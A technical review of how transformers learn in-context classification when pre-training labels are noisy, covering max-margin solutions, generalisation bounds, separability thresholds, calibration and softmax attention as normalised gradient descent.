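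Stacking linear layers helps only partly. The earlier result of Vladymyrov and colleagues implies that a linear transformer of any depth depends on the context only through XᵀX, Xᵀy and ‖y‖², and ‖y‖² is always N when the labels are ±1. XᵀX and Xᵀy are enough to compute the first two terms of the log-likelihood's expansion for small t. The first term, (1 − 2p)t, depends on the data only through Xᵀy, and the second, 2p(1 − p)t², only through XᵀX, because squaring cancels the label. The third term involves yᵢ(xᵢ·μ)³, which neither quantity determines. Exact reweighting therefore needs softmax attention or another nonlinear component.

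The second term is still useful because it captures the shape of the inputs without using their labels. Li, Chang and colleagues test this with missing labels, which carry as much information as labels flipped half the time. With about ten labelled examples at d = 10 and R = 1, adding as many as 10,000 unlabelled inputs did not improve a one-layer model, but it did improve models with two and five layers. According to the paper's formulas, the error falls from about 24% with averaging to about 16% when unlabelled inputs are unlimited.

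The mechanism resembles EM. One layer can revise each label by adding a multiple of xᵢ·(Xᵀy), the current estimate's prediction for that input, and the next layer averages the revised labels. Li, Chang and colleagues prove that L layers can produce powers of XᵀX up to about order 3ᴸ, although at most 2L numbers control all the coefficients. This shows that training can find a procedure beyond averaging when labels are uninformative. However, this case is easier than label flipping because missing labels are marked with a zero, whereas wrong labels are unmarked.

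### Experiments with noisy pre-training

Lutz and colleagues ran the most direct test on softmax transformers. Each of their tasks had three classes, seven dimensions and 64 context examples. The inputs were standard Gaussian, and each input's class was whichever of three random directions it aligned with most. In the noisy version, each label had a 30% chance of changing to one of the two wrong classes. Training used a fresh batch of 8,192 prompts at each of 20,000 steps, so the model couldn't memorise individual labels.

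Lutz and colleagues call the rule they extracted from the clean models a coupled mean-shift classifier. Each layer moves the context points and their labels toward weighted averages of others that resemble them. The weights are a softmax over pairwise scores, and each score is α times the similarity of two inputs plus γ times the agreement of their labels.

The noisy models had the same pattern of weights and were about as accurate as logistic regression and a linear support vector machine. Lutz and colleagues attribute this to wrong labels spreading over the other classes and mostly canceling out in the averages.

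The Bayes-optimal rule for these tasks changes with noise. With clean labels, a single mismatch rules out a candidate set of directions. If 30% of the context labels are wrong, a mismatch only multiplies the candidate's probability by 0.15/0.7, or about 0.2. One might therefore expect the trained model to change visibly.

The unchanged pattern is weaker evidence against such a change than it looks, because the same formula can treat wrong labels in different ways. If γ is much larger than α, points average only with others that have the same given label. In that limit, Lutz and colleagues prove, every context point keeps its given class through all the layers, so the model dilutes wrong labels but never reverses them. With a larger α, a mislabelled point surrounded by another class would gradually take on its neighbours' label, which is much closer to reweighting. The paper describes the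 coefficients as specific to each task, and it bases its evidence of continuity on the pattern of the weights, not the values of α and γ.

There is also less evidence for the noisy models. For clean training, Lutz and colleagues compared the extracted rule with the outputs of an unconstrained transformer and found an R² of about 0.9. For noisy training, they compared the constrained and unconstrained transformers with each other, but not with the extracted rule. A sharper test would measure how the influence of a single context label changes as it contradicts the others more strongly.

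Averaging roughly predicts the results of the earlier runs by Chandrupatla and colleagues, in which 20% of both context and query labels were flipped. With 20 examples in 1,500 dimensions, plain averaging with W equal to the identity would have an accuracy of about 0.53 at R = 1.35, where their model stayed at chance, and 0.80 at R = 8.97, where it reached the ceiling. At R = 1.35, averaging would reach only 0.58 even if every label were clean, so the main problem is the weak signal rather than the flipped labels. Any method would need about d/R⁴ ≈ 450 clean examples to do well at that signal strength.

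The run at R = 1.35 doesn't show what a fully trained model would do either. Chandrupatla and colleagues trained for at most 1,000 steps, and the model reproduced only about 75% of the labels in its prompts. The learned W was evidently still far from the identity, which would have reproduced nearly all the labels because in 1,500 dimensions an example's product with itself outweighs the rest of the prompt.

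Their runs with 30% of labels flipped point the same way:

| d | R | Trained model | Averaging with W = identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6.45 | 0.68 | about 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 7.94 | 0.63 | about 0.68 |
| 1,500 | 8.97 | 0.63 | about 0.68 |

The shortfall in higher dimensions probably reflects too little training. At the start of training, flips in the context and the query each multiply the useful part of the average gradient by 1 − 2p. Going from 20% to 30% flips shrinks that part from 0.36 to 0.16 of its clean size, while the random part stays about the same. The model then needs roughly five times as many tasks to determine W equally well. Noisy query labels therefore slow learning even when tasks never repeat, but they don't change the rule that the model is learning.

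None of these runs could have shown reweighting, because a model with a single matrix W can't do it. The results are consistent with averaging being the best rule available to that model.

### Adversarial pre-training changes the direction

Worst-case noise has a different effect from random noise. In adversarial training, an adversary shifts each training query by up to a fixed distance in the most damaging direction but leaves the context examples unchanged. The model learns to classify the shifted query. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (Kumano, 2026) derives how this training affects linear transformers on Gaussian classification tasks.

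If the spread has covariance Σ, the best classifier for ordinary queries weights the input by Σ⁻¹μ. Under attack, the best weights become

(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ,

where τ grows with the size of the attack. Like a ridge penalty, τ limits how much weight the classifier puts on any one direction. For example, suppose μ has equal components in two directions with variances 1 and 9. The standard classifier weights the first direction nine times as heavily as the second, and with τ = 3 the ratio falls to three. Kumano proves that a deep enough linear transformer learns the robust rule from adversarial pre-training and applies it to new tasks, while standard pre-training doesn't produce it even with unlimited data.

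In Kumano's experiments with six-layer softmax transformers on image classes from Tiny ImageNet, adversarial pre-training raised accuracy under attack from 28% to 53% but lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 77% to 67%. Robust prediction can also require more context examples.

When the variances are all equal, though, (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ points in the same direction as μ for every τ, so standard pre-training is already optimal against such attacks. Even adversarial noise in the training queries is therefore no reason to use an algorithm other than averaging for the equal-variance tasks above.

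## Why do noisy pre-training labels break the proof of generalisation?

Frei and Vardi prove generalisation for the max-margin W, the smallest matrix that gives every pre-training query a margin of at least 1. They see two obstacles to extending the proof to noisy labels. There may be no W that fits every noisy query label, in which case the max-margin solution doesn't exist. If such a W does exist, the max-margin solution has memorised the wrong labels, and "it is not clear that generalization is possible."

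Whether some W fits all the labels depends on how the number of tasks B compares with d², the number of entries in W. In the related model of Rysmakhanov and colleagues, such a W exists for up to about 2d² tasks, or two million at d = 1,000, even if the query labels are completely random. With fewer tasks, gradient descent can fit all the labels, and the remaining question is how the resulting W performs on new tasks.

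### Where the algebra breaks

As in the clean case, a proof has to show that the trace of W is large compared with the norm ‖W‖. Rysmakhanov and colleagues find that in high dimensions these two numbers determine the distribution of their model's output on a new prompt. Their query labels are random, so the same two numbers matter when labels are noisy.

The max-margin W is still a sum of the task matrices A_τ with weights λ_τ that are never negative, but flipping a query label multiplies that task's matrix by −1. Its trace changes from about R² to about −R², so

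tr(W) ≈ R² × (total weight of correctly labelled tasks − total weight of mislabelled tasks).

With clean labels there is nothing to subtract. The minus sign affects the three steps of Frei and Vardi's proof differently:

- **The upper bound on the norm fails.** As noted earlier, 2I/R² gives a mislabelled task a negative margin, so the proof can no longer compare W with it.
- **The lower bound on the trace fails.** The sum of the weights no longer guarantees a large trace, because the weights can be large while the trace is close to zero.
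- **The lower bound on the sum of the weights survives.** It uses only the absolute size of the overlaps between tasks, which flips don't change.

Tightening the estimates is unlikely to repair the proof. The proof would have to control the difference between two totals, and Frei and Vardi's estimates are much too coarse for that. With 100,000 tasks and δ = 0.001, their upper and lower bounds on the sum of the weights differ by a factor of more than 30,000, whereas the two totals in the example below differ by about 4%.

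Fitting the training labels doesn't force the trace to be positive either. When B is well below d², some matrix with a trace of zero fits all the labels, right or wrong, but does no better than chance on new tasks.

### How much harm does memorising do?

The earlier calculation for clean labels extends to the case where each query label is wrong with probability p but the context labels are correct. It is original to this report and is a rough approximation, not a theorem. It again assumes that d is large, that B is far below d², and that the signal is strong enough to neglect the spread.

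Let s_τ be −1 for a mislabelled task and +1 for any other, so that A_τ is about s_τ μμᵀ. The inner product of this matrix with itself is R⁴, and its inner product with the matrix of another task q averages s_τ s_q R⁴/d. If s is the list of all the signs, the table of inner products (the Gram matrix) is about

R⁴(I + ssᵀ/d).

Setting every margin to 1 gives B linear equations for the weights. Their solution is

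λ_τ = (1 − s_τ c)/R⁴, where c = (1 − 2p)B/(B + d).

All these weights are positive, as the max-margin solution requires. The trace and the norm follow:

- tr(W) = (1 − 2p)Bd / (R²(B + d))
- ‖W‖² = [B − (1 − 2p)²B²/(B + d)] / R⁴

The number c is the margin that the other tasks together contribute in favour of a task's true label. With d = 1,000, B = 10,000 and p = 0.1, c is 0.73. A correctly labelled task has to add only 0.27 to reach a margin of 1. A mislabelled task has to cancel the 0.73 and then reach a margin of 1 in favour of the wrong label, so it has to add 1.73. Each mislabelled task therefore gets 6.3 times the weight of a correctly labelled one.

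As B grows, this factor approaches (1 − p)/p, which is 9. There are nine correctly labelled tasks for every mislabelled one, so the two totals almost cancel. The trace does not vanish, because the totals grow with B. At B = 10,000 the trace is 727/R², compared with 909/R² for clean labels.

The norm suffers much more. Rearranging the formula gives

R⁴‖W‖² = 4p(1 − p)B + (1 − 2p)² Bd/(B + d).

The last term never exceeds d. The term 4p(1 − p)B comes from memorising wrong labels, and it grows with every added task.

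The table shows the result for d = 1,000. The ratio of trace to norm is at most √d ≈ 32, and only a multiple of the identity reaches that limit. The error rates are for clean queries from new tasks with a fairly weak signal (R̃ = 5) and 200 correctly labelled context examples.

| Pre-training tasks | Trace/norm, clean | Trace/norm, p = 0.1 | Error, clean | Error, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 22 | 15 | 0.07% | 1.5% |
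| 10,000 | 30 | 11 | under 0.01% | 6% |
| 100,000 | 31 | 4 | under 0.01% | 28% |

(The last row is the least accurate, because B is already a tenth of d². Chance overlaps between tasks, which the calculation ignores, would make the noisy results slightly worse.)

More pre-training tasks always help when the labels are clean. If the labels are noisy, the ratio peaks at about B = d/(2√(p(1 − p))), or 1,700 tasks in this example, and then declines because each added task brings more memorised noise than useful signal.

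Even so, memorising does not destroy the signal. If the new tasks have as strong a signal as the training tasks, the model trained on 100,000 noisy tasks still gets well over 99% of clean queries right. The max-margin solution keeps a positive trace because this lets it fit the labels with a smaller norm. At B = 10,000, a matrix with zero trace would need a squared norm of about 10,000/R⁴ to fit the same labels, whereas the max-margin W needs about 4,200/R⁴.

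Wrong labels do little damage unless W fits them exactly. If every task had the same weight, as after a single gradient step from zero, the ratio at B = 10,000 would be 29 even with a tenth of the labels flipped. That W wouldn't have memorised the flipped labels, so its predictions for those training queries would differ from them.

### Why the size of W gives no guarantee

Without the trace argument, one could turn to the general theory of linear classifiers. Its main tool is uniform convergence: a bound on the gap between training and test error that holds for every model in some class at once, and so also for the trained one. For classifiers of limited norm, the standard bound on this gap is a constant times

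(norm of the weights × typical length of a data point) / (margin × √(number of data points)).

In pre-training, each task is one data point, A_τ, of length about R², and the margin is 1. The bound is therefore proportional to ‖W‖R²/√B. With clean labels, this is about √(d/B) once B is well above d, so more tasks give a better guarantee. With flipped labels, it levels off at 2√(p(1 − p)), which is 0.6 at p = 0.1.

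| Pre-training tasks (d = 1,000) | Clean labels | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 10,000 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.61 |

An error bound of 0.6 is useless because random guessing has an error of 0.5, and the constants in standard bounds usually make the bound even larger. The actual error on new tasks with a strong signal would be close to 0.1, the share of query labels that are wrong.

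The bound is so weak because the zero-trace matrix has a norm close to that of the max-margin W. With B = 10,000 tasks and a tenth of the labels flipped (p = 0.1), its norm is only 1.5 times as large, so a bound that covers every fitting matrix up to that size has to allow for an error of one half. With clean labels, the ratio is 3.3 at 10,000 tasks and 10 at 100,000, so a small norm becomes good evidence of a large trace. With a tenth of the labels flipped, the ratio never exceeds 1.7, however many tasks there are.

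### The same failure in models that predict well

A bound of this kind can also fail when every label is correct. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) constructs a linear classifier for which the standard bound stays constant as the training set grows, although the test error is tiny. Each input has a few signal coordinates and many noise coordinates. The learned weights are the sum of yᵢxᵢ over the training set, the same kind of sum that the one-layer transformer computes from its prompt.

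In their example, a positive score means a correct answer, and the signal adds 4 to the score of any input. The weights also contain the noise from each training input, which adds about 32 to that input's score. For a new input, the noise adds almost nothing if there are enough noise coordinates. The classifier therefore gets both kinds of input right, with scores of about 36 for training inputs and 4 for new ones.

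Reversing the sign of every noise coordinate in the training set gives a set that is exactly as likely to occur, but the classifier gets every example in it wrong, with scores of about 4 − 32 = −28. A two-sided uniform bound has to limit the gap between test error and error on a sample for all likely samples, including the reversed one. The gap for the reversed set is nearly 1, so the bound is too. This is true even if the class includes only the classifiers that training produces, all of which have a small test error.

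Nagarajan and Kolter also measured several published bounds on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. As the training set grew, the test error fell but the bounds rose, because the norms of the weights grew. This problem was less severe with larger training batches. They note that Belkin and co-workers had seen similar growth in norms in kernel methods and had attributed it to label noise.

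Their theorem leaves a gap, because a guarantee of good performance needs only a one-sided bound, which ensures that the test error is not much higher than the training error. *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (Glasgow, Wei and colleagues, 2022) closes that gap under slightly stronger assumptions. It proves that one-sided uniform bounds also fail in a similar linear problem with clean labels and in one with a two-layer network. Classical margin bounds, in which the guarantee improves as a power of the margin, fail in both settings too. Yet any classifier close to the maximum margin provably has almost no test error in these settings.

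The linear case closely resembles the transformer's W. Weights that point along the true signal have a margin of 1, and weights that only memorise the training inputs can have a larger one, say 2. The max-margin solution mixes the two and has a margin of √5 ≈ 2.24. The memorising weights reach 89% of that margin but do no better than chance on new inputs. The mixture generalises in high dimensions because its memorised part barely affects predictions on new inputs. A proof of generalisation therefore has to use the fact that the solution's margin is nearly the largest possible, because a large margin alone is not enough.

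These results show that a model can generalise even when uniform convergence can't prove it. They are not evidence that a transformer which has memorised wrong labels will fail. Glasgow and colleagues also point out that penalising large weights can avoid the overfitting when labels are noisy, as the equal-weight example above suggests. This can't work in their clean problem because the memorising component has the smaller norm.

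### What can the learned weights alone reveal?

Label noise raises a further difficulty. *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (Bartlett and Long, 2020) studies linear regression, and considers error bounds computed only from the number of examples, the desired confidence and the smallest weight vector that fits all the noisy labels. The paper proves that if such a bound is valid for a broad enough set of problems and doesn't worsen too quickly with more data, it must sometimes be far too pessimistic. This holds whether the bound comes from uniform convergence or any other argument. For some harmless-looking problems, the bound usually stays above a fixed constant while the true excess error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of examples.

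The proof compares two kinds of problem:

1. Inputs come from a continuous distribution in very many dimensions. A test input never coincides with a training input, and the memorised noise does little harm.
2. Inputs come from a finite pool only a constant factor larger than the training set. Many test inputs are repeats of training inputs with freshly drawn noise, so each memorised error costs something.

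Bartlett and Long match the label noise so that the learned weights have the same distribution whether the data come from a finite pool or a continuous distribution. A bound that depends only on those weights therefore behaves the same in both cases. If it is large enough to hold for the finite pool, it is much too large for the continuous distribution.

The theorem doesn't cover the max-margin W, but the same ambiguity arises there. Suppose a model has memorised query labels of which 10% are wrong. If it is tested again on the same prompts and queries with freshly drawn noisy labels, its answers will disagree with 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of them. On new tasks with a strong signal, its error can be close to 10%. We can't tell from the size of W which test the model will face. Frei and Vardi's method avoids this limitation by using the fact that the centres of new tasks point in random directions.

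Another standard way to prove generalisation is a stability argument, which shows that replacing one training example barely changes the learned model. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) explains why stability arguments also fail when a model fits noise exactly. Replacing one example can change the model noticeably, but mostly in directions that hardly affect the average test error. In the calculation above, flipping one query label reverses the model's answer on that task but changes its typical score on a new task by only order 1/d.

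### Can a sharper bound succeed?

Later work has rescued norm-based bounds in some noisy problems by making them exact enough. Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, study linear regression with Gaussian inputs and noise of variance σ². They consider only models with zero training error, and prove that every such model with norm at most b has a test error of at most about

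b² × (average squared length of an input) / n.

When the inputs have enough low-variance directions to absorb the noise, the lowest-norm model that fits the training data has a squared norm of about σ²n divided by the average squared length of an input. Substituting this into the bound gives σ², the lowest error any model can achieve. If the bound were loose by a factor of two, it would only guarantee an error of at most 2σ². Earlier bounds of the same form had large constants and logarithmic factors, so they couldn't explain why models that fit noise predict well.

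This doesn't contradict Bartlett and Long's theorem. Koehler and colleagues point out that the bounds in the theorem can't take into account that the training error is zero, or how noisy the labels are.

*A Non-Asymptotic Moreau Envelope Theory for High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Zhou, Koehler and colleagues, 2022) extends the argument to max-margin classifiers that fit noisy labels. It replaces the squared error with the squared hinge loss, which is (1 − margin)² for margins below 1 and zero otherwise. If a classifier has zero training loss, the bound on its test loss is again its squared norm times the average squared length of an input, divided by n, up to smaller terms.

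If the bound applied to the transformer, it would be the square of ‖W‖R²/√B, which levelled off at 0.6. With a flip rate of p, the lowest possible squared hinge loss is 4p(1 − p), or 0.36 at p = 0.1. A model reaches it by giving every query a margin of 1 − 2p toward its true label. The squared quantity therefore levels off at exactly the loss of the best possible model, so the bound is very informative, even though it looked useless.

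The guarantee can be worked out for B = 10,000, where the squared quantity is about 0.42:

- A query on which the model predicts the wrong true class has an average loss of at least 1, so it adds at least 0.64 to the minimum of 0.36.
- The bound leaves an excess of only 0.06. At most about 0.06/0.64, or roughly 10%, of new queries can be of this kind.
- If the bound were twice as large, at 0.84, up to 75% of queries could be of this kind, and the guarantee would be worthless.

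With an exact constant, then, we could use the norm of W to prove that a model that has memorised wrong labels gets about 90% of the true classes right on new tasks like those in pre-training. But Zhou and colleagues' theorem requires Gaussian inputs. In pre-training, the matrices A_τ serve as the inputs, and their entries are products of a context average and a query, so they are not Gaussian. Zhou and colleagues report simulations suggesting that their bound holds more widely, but they don't prove it. For models that fit noise, *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) extends proofs to other norms and input distributions, assuming uniform concentration. To use either result here, we would first have to show that the matrices A_τ meet its conditions or behave enough like Gaussian inputs.

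## When can noisy labels be memorised, and what is learned when they cannot?

Frei and Vardi's proof concerns the max-margin W, which exists only if some W fits every pre-training label. With enough noisy tasks, no such W exists, and gradient descent converges to a different W. The number of tasks at which this happens depends on the number of entries in W and on how closely the labels follow the signal.

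### Counting the labellings that W can fit

In the one-layer model, each pre-training task is a single data point, the matrix A_τ, and W has d² free entries. If the number of tasks B is at most d², then for any labels some W fits them, because fixing the values of the B margins gives B independent linear equations in d² unknowns.

For larger B, Thomas Cover worked out the answer in 1965. Take B points in P dimensions, and let C(B, P) be the number of ways to label them that some weight vector can reproduce. Now add a point. Every separable labelling of the old points extends to the new point in at least one way, and in both ways if a separating boundary can pass exactly through it. A boundary that has to pass through a given point has one dimension fewer to work with, so

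C(B + 1, P) = C(B, P) + C(B, P − 1).

Solving this recursion and dividing by 2^B, the number of possible labellings, gives the probability that random labels are separable. It equals the probability that B − 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most P − 1 heads, which is exactly one half at B = 2P. At d = 64, W has P = 4,096 entries, so the boundary is at 8,192 tasks. The probability falls sharply around this boundary, from about 98% at 8,000 tasks to about 1% at 8,400.

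The count doesn't depend on the input distribution, as long as no P of the points are linearly dependent. The matrices A_τ meet this condition when the inputs are continuous. But the query labels have to be independent fair coin tosses.

### How a signal moves the boundary

Labels that partly follow a linear rule are easier to fit than purely random labels, so the boundary moves up. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, proved how far it moves for ordinary logistic regression with Gaussian inputs. Koriyama and Bellec (2025), in *Phase transitions for the existence of unregularized M-estimators in single index models*, extended the result to other relations between input and label. Rysmakhanov and colleagues apply the result to pre-training.

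In these tasks, w is a random unit vector and the inputs x are standard Gaussian. An input's position along w is q = w·x. Its label is positive with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βq)), so βq is the true log-odds of the positive class. At β = 0 the labels are coin tosses, and as β grows they approach the sign of q. Context and query labels follow the same rule. N grows in proportion to d, and B in proportion to d².

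This noise falls mostly on inputs near the class boundary, whereas uniform label flipping affects all inputs equally often. At β = 1, the label doesn't match the sign of q half the time at q = 0, 27% of the time at |q| = 1 and 5% of the time at |q| = 3. Overall, about a third of the labels don't match.

The boundary is the value of B that satisfies

d²/B = the minimum over t of E[max(0, G − tV)²],

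V = s(cq + e√(d/2N)) / √(c² + d/2N).

(This is a slightly rearranged form of the formula in the paper.) Its parts are:

- **s** is the query label, written as +1 or −1.
- **cq** is the signal that a very long prompt would supply. The constant c is the average of q/(1 + e^(−βq)), which is 0 at β = 0, 0.21 at β = 1 and never more than 0.40.
- **e√(d/2N)** is the error from a short prompt, where e is standard Gaussian.
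- **V** is therefore the margin that a multiple of the identity gives the task, scaled to have a mean square of 1.
- **t** is the amount of the identity mixed into W, and **G** is a standard Gaussian that represents the other directions of W.

(Rysmakhanov and colleagues code the labels as 0 and 1, so only positive examples enter the context average. It takes twice as many examples to make that average as accurate as one with labels of ±1.)

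The expectation in the formula comes from a geometric argument. The margins of the B tasks form a vector whose entries must all be positive. The identity contributes t times the vector of V values, and the remaining directions of W span a random subspace. Adding a vector from this subspace can make every margin positive if the subspace's dimension exceeds the typical squared distance from a random Gaussian vector to the region of allowed margins. Dividing that squared distance by B gives the expectation.

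With coin-toss labels, V is negative as often as positive, so the best t is zero, the expectation is one half, and the boundary is Cover's 2d². When V is mostly positive, mixing in some of the identity makes the expectation smaller, so more tasks are separable. The table gives the boundary as a multiple of d².

| | N = d | N = 4d | Very long contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 2.02 | 2.06 | 2.28 |
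| β = 4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

Longer contexts raise the boundary because the context average points closer to w, so the identity alone gets more of the margins right. Cleaner labels raise it for the same reason, and also because fewer query labels contradict w. Short prompts limit the gain from cleaner labels. Even if every label equals the sign of q, the boundary at N = 4d is only about 2.9d², because an inaccurate context average puts many queries on the wrong side.

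The number of tasks W can fit depends on the kind of label noise as well as the amount. At β = 4, about 13% of labels are on the wrong side of the class boundary, and with very long contexts W can fit 4.5d² tasks. If 13% of labels are wrong regardless of q, the same formula gives about 2.7d². The number is lower because fitting a wrong label on a clear case requires a much larger change in W than fitting one on a doubtful case.

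### Two different kinds of solution

Below the boundary, unregularised training sends the weights to infinity in the direction of the max-margin solution. Soudry and colleagues show that the size of the weights grows like the logarithm of the number of steps. The predicted classes eventually stop changing, but the predicted probabilities keep moving toward 0 and 1. With noisy labels, some of these confident predictions are wrong, so the test log-loss (the logistic loss on new tasks) grows without limit even when the error rate is stable.

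Above the boundary, every direction of W gets at least one training label wrong, so scaling W up eventually raises the loss. A single W of finite size then minimises the loss. Wrong labels still influence this W, but it can't fit them all.

Just above the boundary, the best W is finite but very large. Deng, Kammoun and Thrampoulidis (2019), in *A model of Double Descent for High-dimensional Binary Linear Classification*, worked out the test error on both sides of the boundary for ordinary linear classifiers and found that it can fall, rise toward the boundary and fall again. *Generalisation error in learning with random features and the hidden manifold model* (2020) compares this peak with the one for squared error. The squared-error peak comes where there is one training case per parameter, and the logistic peak comes where the data become separable. This matches the two in-context theories.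 In the regression model of Lu and colleagues, the peak is at B = d², and in classification with weak signals it is slightly above 2d².

A small penalty on large weights keeps W finite on both sides and, as in regression, flattens the peak.

### Why unlimited tasks give a multiple of the identity

As explained earlier, rotating all the tasks leaves the best W unchanged when tasks are unlimited and the loss includes a small penalty on large weights. The same is true of reflections, so W = OWOᵀ for every rotation or reflection O.

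Two choices of O are enough to determine its form:

1. Reversing the sign of coordinate i reverses every off-diagonal entry of W in row i and column i. These entries can only stay the same if they are zero.
2. Swapping coordinates i and j swaps the corresponding diagonal entries, so all diagonal entries are equal.

The argument relies only on the symmetry of the labels, so it holds for any signal strength and any noise that affects all directions equally, including uniform flips. Noise can change the size of the best W in this limit, but not its shape.

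The shape does change if the inputs vary more in some directions than in others. In *On the Training Convergence of Transformers for In-Context Classification of Gaussian Mixtures*, Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) study two Gaussian classes that share a covariance Λ. They prove that, with unlimited tasks, the best W is unique and finite even without a penalty. It approaches 2Λ⁻¹ as the training prompt length N grows, and the remaining difference shrinks as 1/N. With this W, the model approximates linear discriminant analysis, a standard classifier for such data. Gradient descent also converges much faster than in the separable case, because each step shrinks the distance to the best W by at least a constant factor.

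### The three parts of a prediction

For a finite number of tasks above the boundary, Rysmakhanov and colleagues derive the whole distribution of the model's output on a new task. As noted earlier, it depends on W only through the trace and the norm. With a = tr(W)/d and b = ‖W‖²/d, the predicted log-odds behave like

a·c·q + e′ √( b·d/(2M) + (b − a²)c² ),

where M is the number of examples in the test prompt and e′ is a standard Gaussian independent of q.

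The first term is the true log-odds βq multiplied by ac/β. Under the square root, b·d/(2M) is the noise from a short test prompt, which vanishes as M grows. The last term is the distortion from having too few pre-training tasks. It comes from the part of W outside the identity and doesn't depend on M. Numerically, it shrinks roughly as d²/B, though the paper doesn't prove this rate.

The model recovers the true log-odds only when the prompts are very long and the set of tasks is very large. At β = 1, that requires W to be about 4.8 times the identity. If the training prompts have only N = 4d examples, the best W is about 1.06 times the identity, even with unlimited tasks. Smaller predictions work better when the context averages are noisy, just as a smaller step worked better with noise in regression.

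### Why calibration can worsen while error falls

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, 70% of the queries it gives a 70% chance of being positive should be positive. Multiplying all the log-odds by five changes the calibration but not the classification error, which depends only on their signs.

The table shows what happens when the model above, trained with unlimited tasks at β = 1 and N = 4d, gets longer prompts at test time.

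| | M = 4d | Very long test prompts | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification error | 42% | 33% | 33% |
| Log-loss | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Calibration | nearly correct | far too cautious | correct |

With very long prompts, the model chooses the best possible class for every query. But its log-odds are only 22% of the true ones, because W is still scaled for noisy context averages. A query with an 88% chance of being positive gets a prediction of 61%. This poor calibration cancels most of the benefit of the longer prompt, so log-loss improves only slightly.

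Adding pre-training tasks can have the same effect. Near the separability boundary, W is very large and the model is overconfident. As tasks are added, W shrinks and becomes less distorted, which lowers the error. If the test prompts are much longer than the training prompts, the model also goes from overconfident to underconfident and can end up worse calibrated than at an intermediate number of tasks. The calibration curves of Rysmakhanov and colleagues, which they computed for nearly infinite test prompts, show such shifts in both directions.

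Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, prove that ordinary logistic regression without a penalty is overconfident at every confidence level, even when the model is correct and the data plentiful. The excess confidence is roughly proportional to the number of parameters divided by the number of cases. If test and training prompts have the same length, in-context predictions should show a similar excess, of order d²/B. They can also be underconfident, because the test prompt can be more informative than the prompts used to fit W.

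Accuracy and calibration can also diverge in language models. Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, found that accuracy generally rose with the number of examples in the prompt, while calibration error changed erratically. On one tool-use task, calibration error grew while accuracy remained stable. They trained a small transformer to correct a language model's confidence, using that model's predictions on the labelled examples in the prompt. The small transformer reduced average calibration error by 41–73% on four language models it hadn't seen in training. So the prompt contains useful information about calibration that the language models don't fully use. It is unknown whether their miscalibration has the same cause as the linear model's.

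TabPFN, a transformer pre-trained on synthetic classification tasks, shows the opposite pattern. *TabPFN beyond Tabular Data* (2026) tested it on features taken from other neural networks. It had a lower calibration error than all eight alternatives in tests with at least 20 examples per class and at most 96 feature dimensions, but its advantage in accuracy was less consistent. With five examples per class, its accuracy was 0.742, compared with 0.787 for logistic regression.

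### How well supported is the theory?

In their derivation, Rysmakhanov and colleagues remove one prompt from the training set and calculate how the fitted W changes, a technique from physics known as the cavity method. They assume that removing the prompt barely changes the curvature of the loss, that a and b settle at fixed values as d grows, and that the prediction for the removed prompt behaves like the prediction for a new one.

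The boundary formula also assumes that Koriyama and Bellec's theorem, which requires Gaussian inputs, still holds when the inputs are products of a query and a context average. Rysmakhanov and colleagues call this step heuristic. It isn't needed at zero signal, because Cover's count applies directly.

The simulations support the formulas. With d = 64, β = 1 and N = M = 4d, the test loss peaked at the predicted boundary of about 8,400 tasks. Classification error also followed the theory at d = 32, where it was close to chance for short contexts and approached the lowest possible error for long ones.

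Those runs trained the simplified model, in which W is a single matrix. The paper also tested a more realistic model, a linear attention layer with d = 16 and all its weight matrices trained. The distribution of this layer's log-odds was close to the prediction, with small deviations in the tails when contexts were short or there were few tasks.

Softmax attention matched the linear theory only qualitatively. At d = 32 and β = 4, longer contexts widened the distribution of log-odds and brought it closer to the true one, as in the theory. More tasks narrowed the distribution but did not consistently bring it closer to the true one. The softmax model had a lower log-loss than the linear theory at B = 5d² and a higher one at B = 20d². This run started from identity matrices and used weight decay and early stopping, so it is weak evidence about what a model would learn from a random start without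 regularisation.

### What softmax attention can do instead

Softmax attention isn't limited to a plain average of the context. Zhang and Cao (2026), in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, construct a transformer in which each layer updates an estimate θ of the task's direction:

new θ = θ + α Σ pᵢyᵢxᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp(−yᵢxᵢ·θ).

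The softmax weights pᵢ sum to one. The weighted sum Σᵢ pᵢyᵢxᵢ equals the negative gradient of the average exponential loss on the context, divided by the loss itself, so each layer performs one step of normalised gradient descent. Starting from θ = 0, the first layer computes the plain average of yᵢxᵢ. Later layers give more weight to examples that θ fits badly.

For separable prompts, θ approaches the max-margin direction of the context examples. After L layers, the error in direction is at most of order (log N)/(αL). With ordinary gradient descent, this error shrinks only at a rate of about 1/log L, so it would need far more layers to get as close. The distance from the true direction also includes the error from having only N examples, and is bounded by about (log N)/(αL) + d/N, up to logarithms.

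Zhang and Cao also show that training can find such a layer. They train one softmax layer to imitate a single step of ordinary gradient descent, and prove that it converges to nearly the construction above when N is at least of order d². They take this as evidence that a transformer can discover an algorithm different from its teacher's, which seems too strong a conclusion for this set-up. With long prompts and the random unit-length starting points used in training, the exponential loss is almost the same for every prompt, so dividing by it changes little except the step size. A softmax layer also can't avoid this normalisation.

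Their experiments with models trained from scratch are better evidence. These models apply the same layer 5, 10 or 20 times, and were trained with the true direction as the target instead of a teacher's step. The deeper models had lower loss, and the weights of the 20-layer model had the pattern of the construction.

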